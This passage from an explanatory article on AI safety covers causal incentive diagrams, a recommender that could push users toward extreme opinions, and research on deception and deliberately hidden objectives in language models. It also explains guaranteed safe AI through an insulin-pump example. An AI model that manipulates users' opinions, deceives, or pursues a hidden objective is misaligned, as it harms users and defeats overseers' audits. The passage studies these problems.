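The diagram also suggests a remedy, which is to define the utility as the number of clicks predicted from users' original opinions. No path then leads from their later opinions to the utility. Extreme posts now score 30% and neutral ones 40%, so the system chooses neutral posts. Everitt and colleagues proved that if no such path exists, the agent has no incentive of this kind, whatever the numbers. If a path exists, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers. Even without the incentive, a post chosen for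 other reasons could still make someone an extremist.

Researchers have used these diagrams to analyse reward tampering and fairness. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used a related framework to define deception and reduce it in experiments with small agents and language models. Applying the method to a leading model is much harder because the diagram has to include every relevant way the system affects people. The diagram also describes what an agent with a given objective would gain, but a trained network may have learned a different objective, as Marks and colleagues deliberately trained their model to do. Researchers then need audits and interpretability to find the actual objective.

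### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more demanding approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The system itself can be an opaque network, because the proof concerns only its behavior.

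Take a controller for an insulin pump. The specification is that a patient's blood sugar must stay at or above 4 units, and it is now at 9. According to the world model, each dose unit of insulin lowers it by between 1 and 3. For a dose d, the verifier has to check the worst case:

9 − 3d ≥ 4

It therefore accepts any dose up to 1.67. A dose of 1.6 leaves the blood sugar at 4.2 or higher. But if exercise has made the patient more sensitive than the world model assumes, and each unit lowers the level by 4, the same dose brings it down to 2.6, even though the proof was correct. A controller that never gave any insulin would pass too, though it could kill the patient. One can add an upper limit for blood sugar, but someone still has to think of each remaining harm.

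The uncertainty about the world model limits the whole guarantee. If ε is the proven risk within the model and δ is the probability that the model fails to cover what actually happens, then

risk of a specified harm ≤ ε + δ

If the proven risk is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the overall risk can only be guaranteed to be below about 1%. Better measurements of patients could lower this limit, but better proofs cannot.

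The approach has worked best where the world is simple or artificial. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The AI-written proofs for software libraries work at a larger scale because the relevant world is mostly a processor with known rules. An assistant that gives medical advice or manages a company acts on people, and nobody has a world model of people accurate enough for such a proof. A specification of "harm" would also have to settle cases people disagree about.

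Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has become less pessimistic about doing without such guarantees. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. This is a personal judgement, and even 5–8% is far above the risk engineers would accept for an aircraft or an insulin pump.
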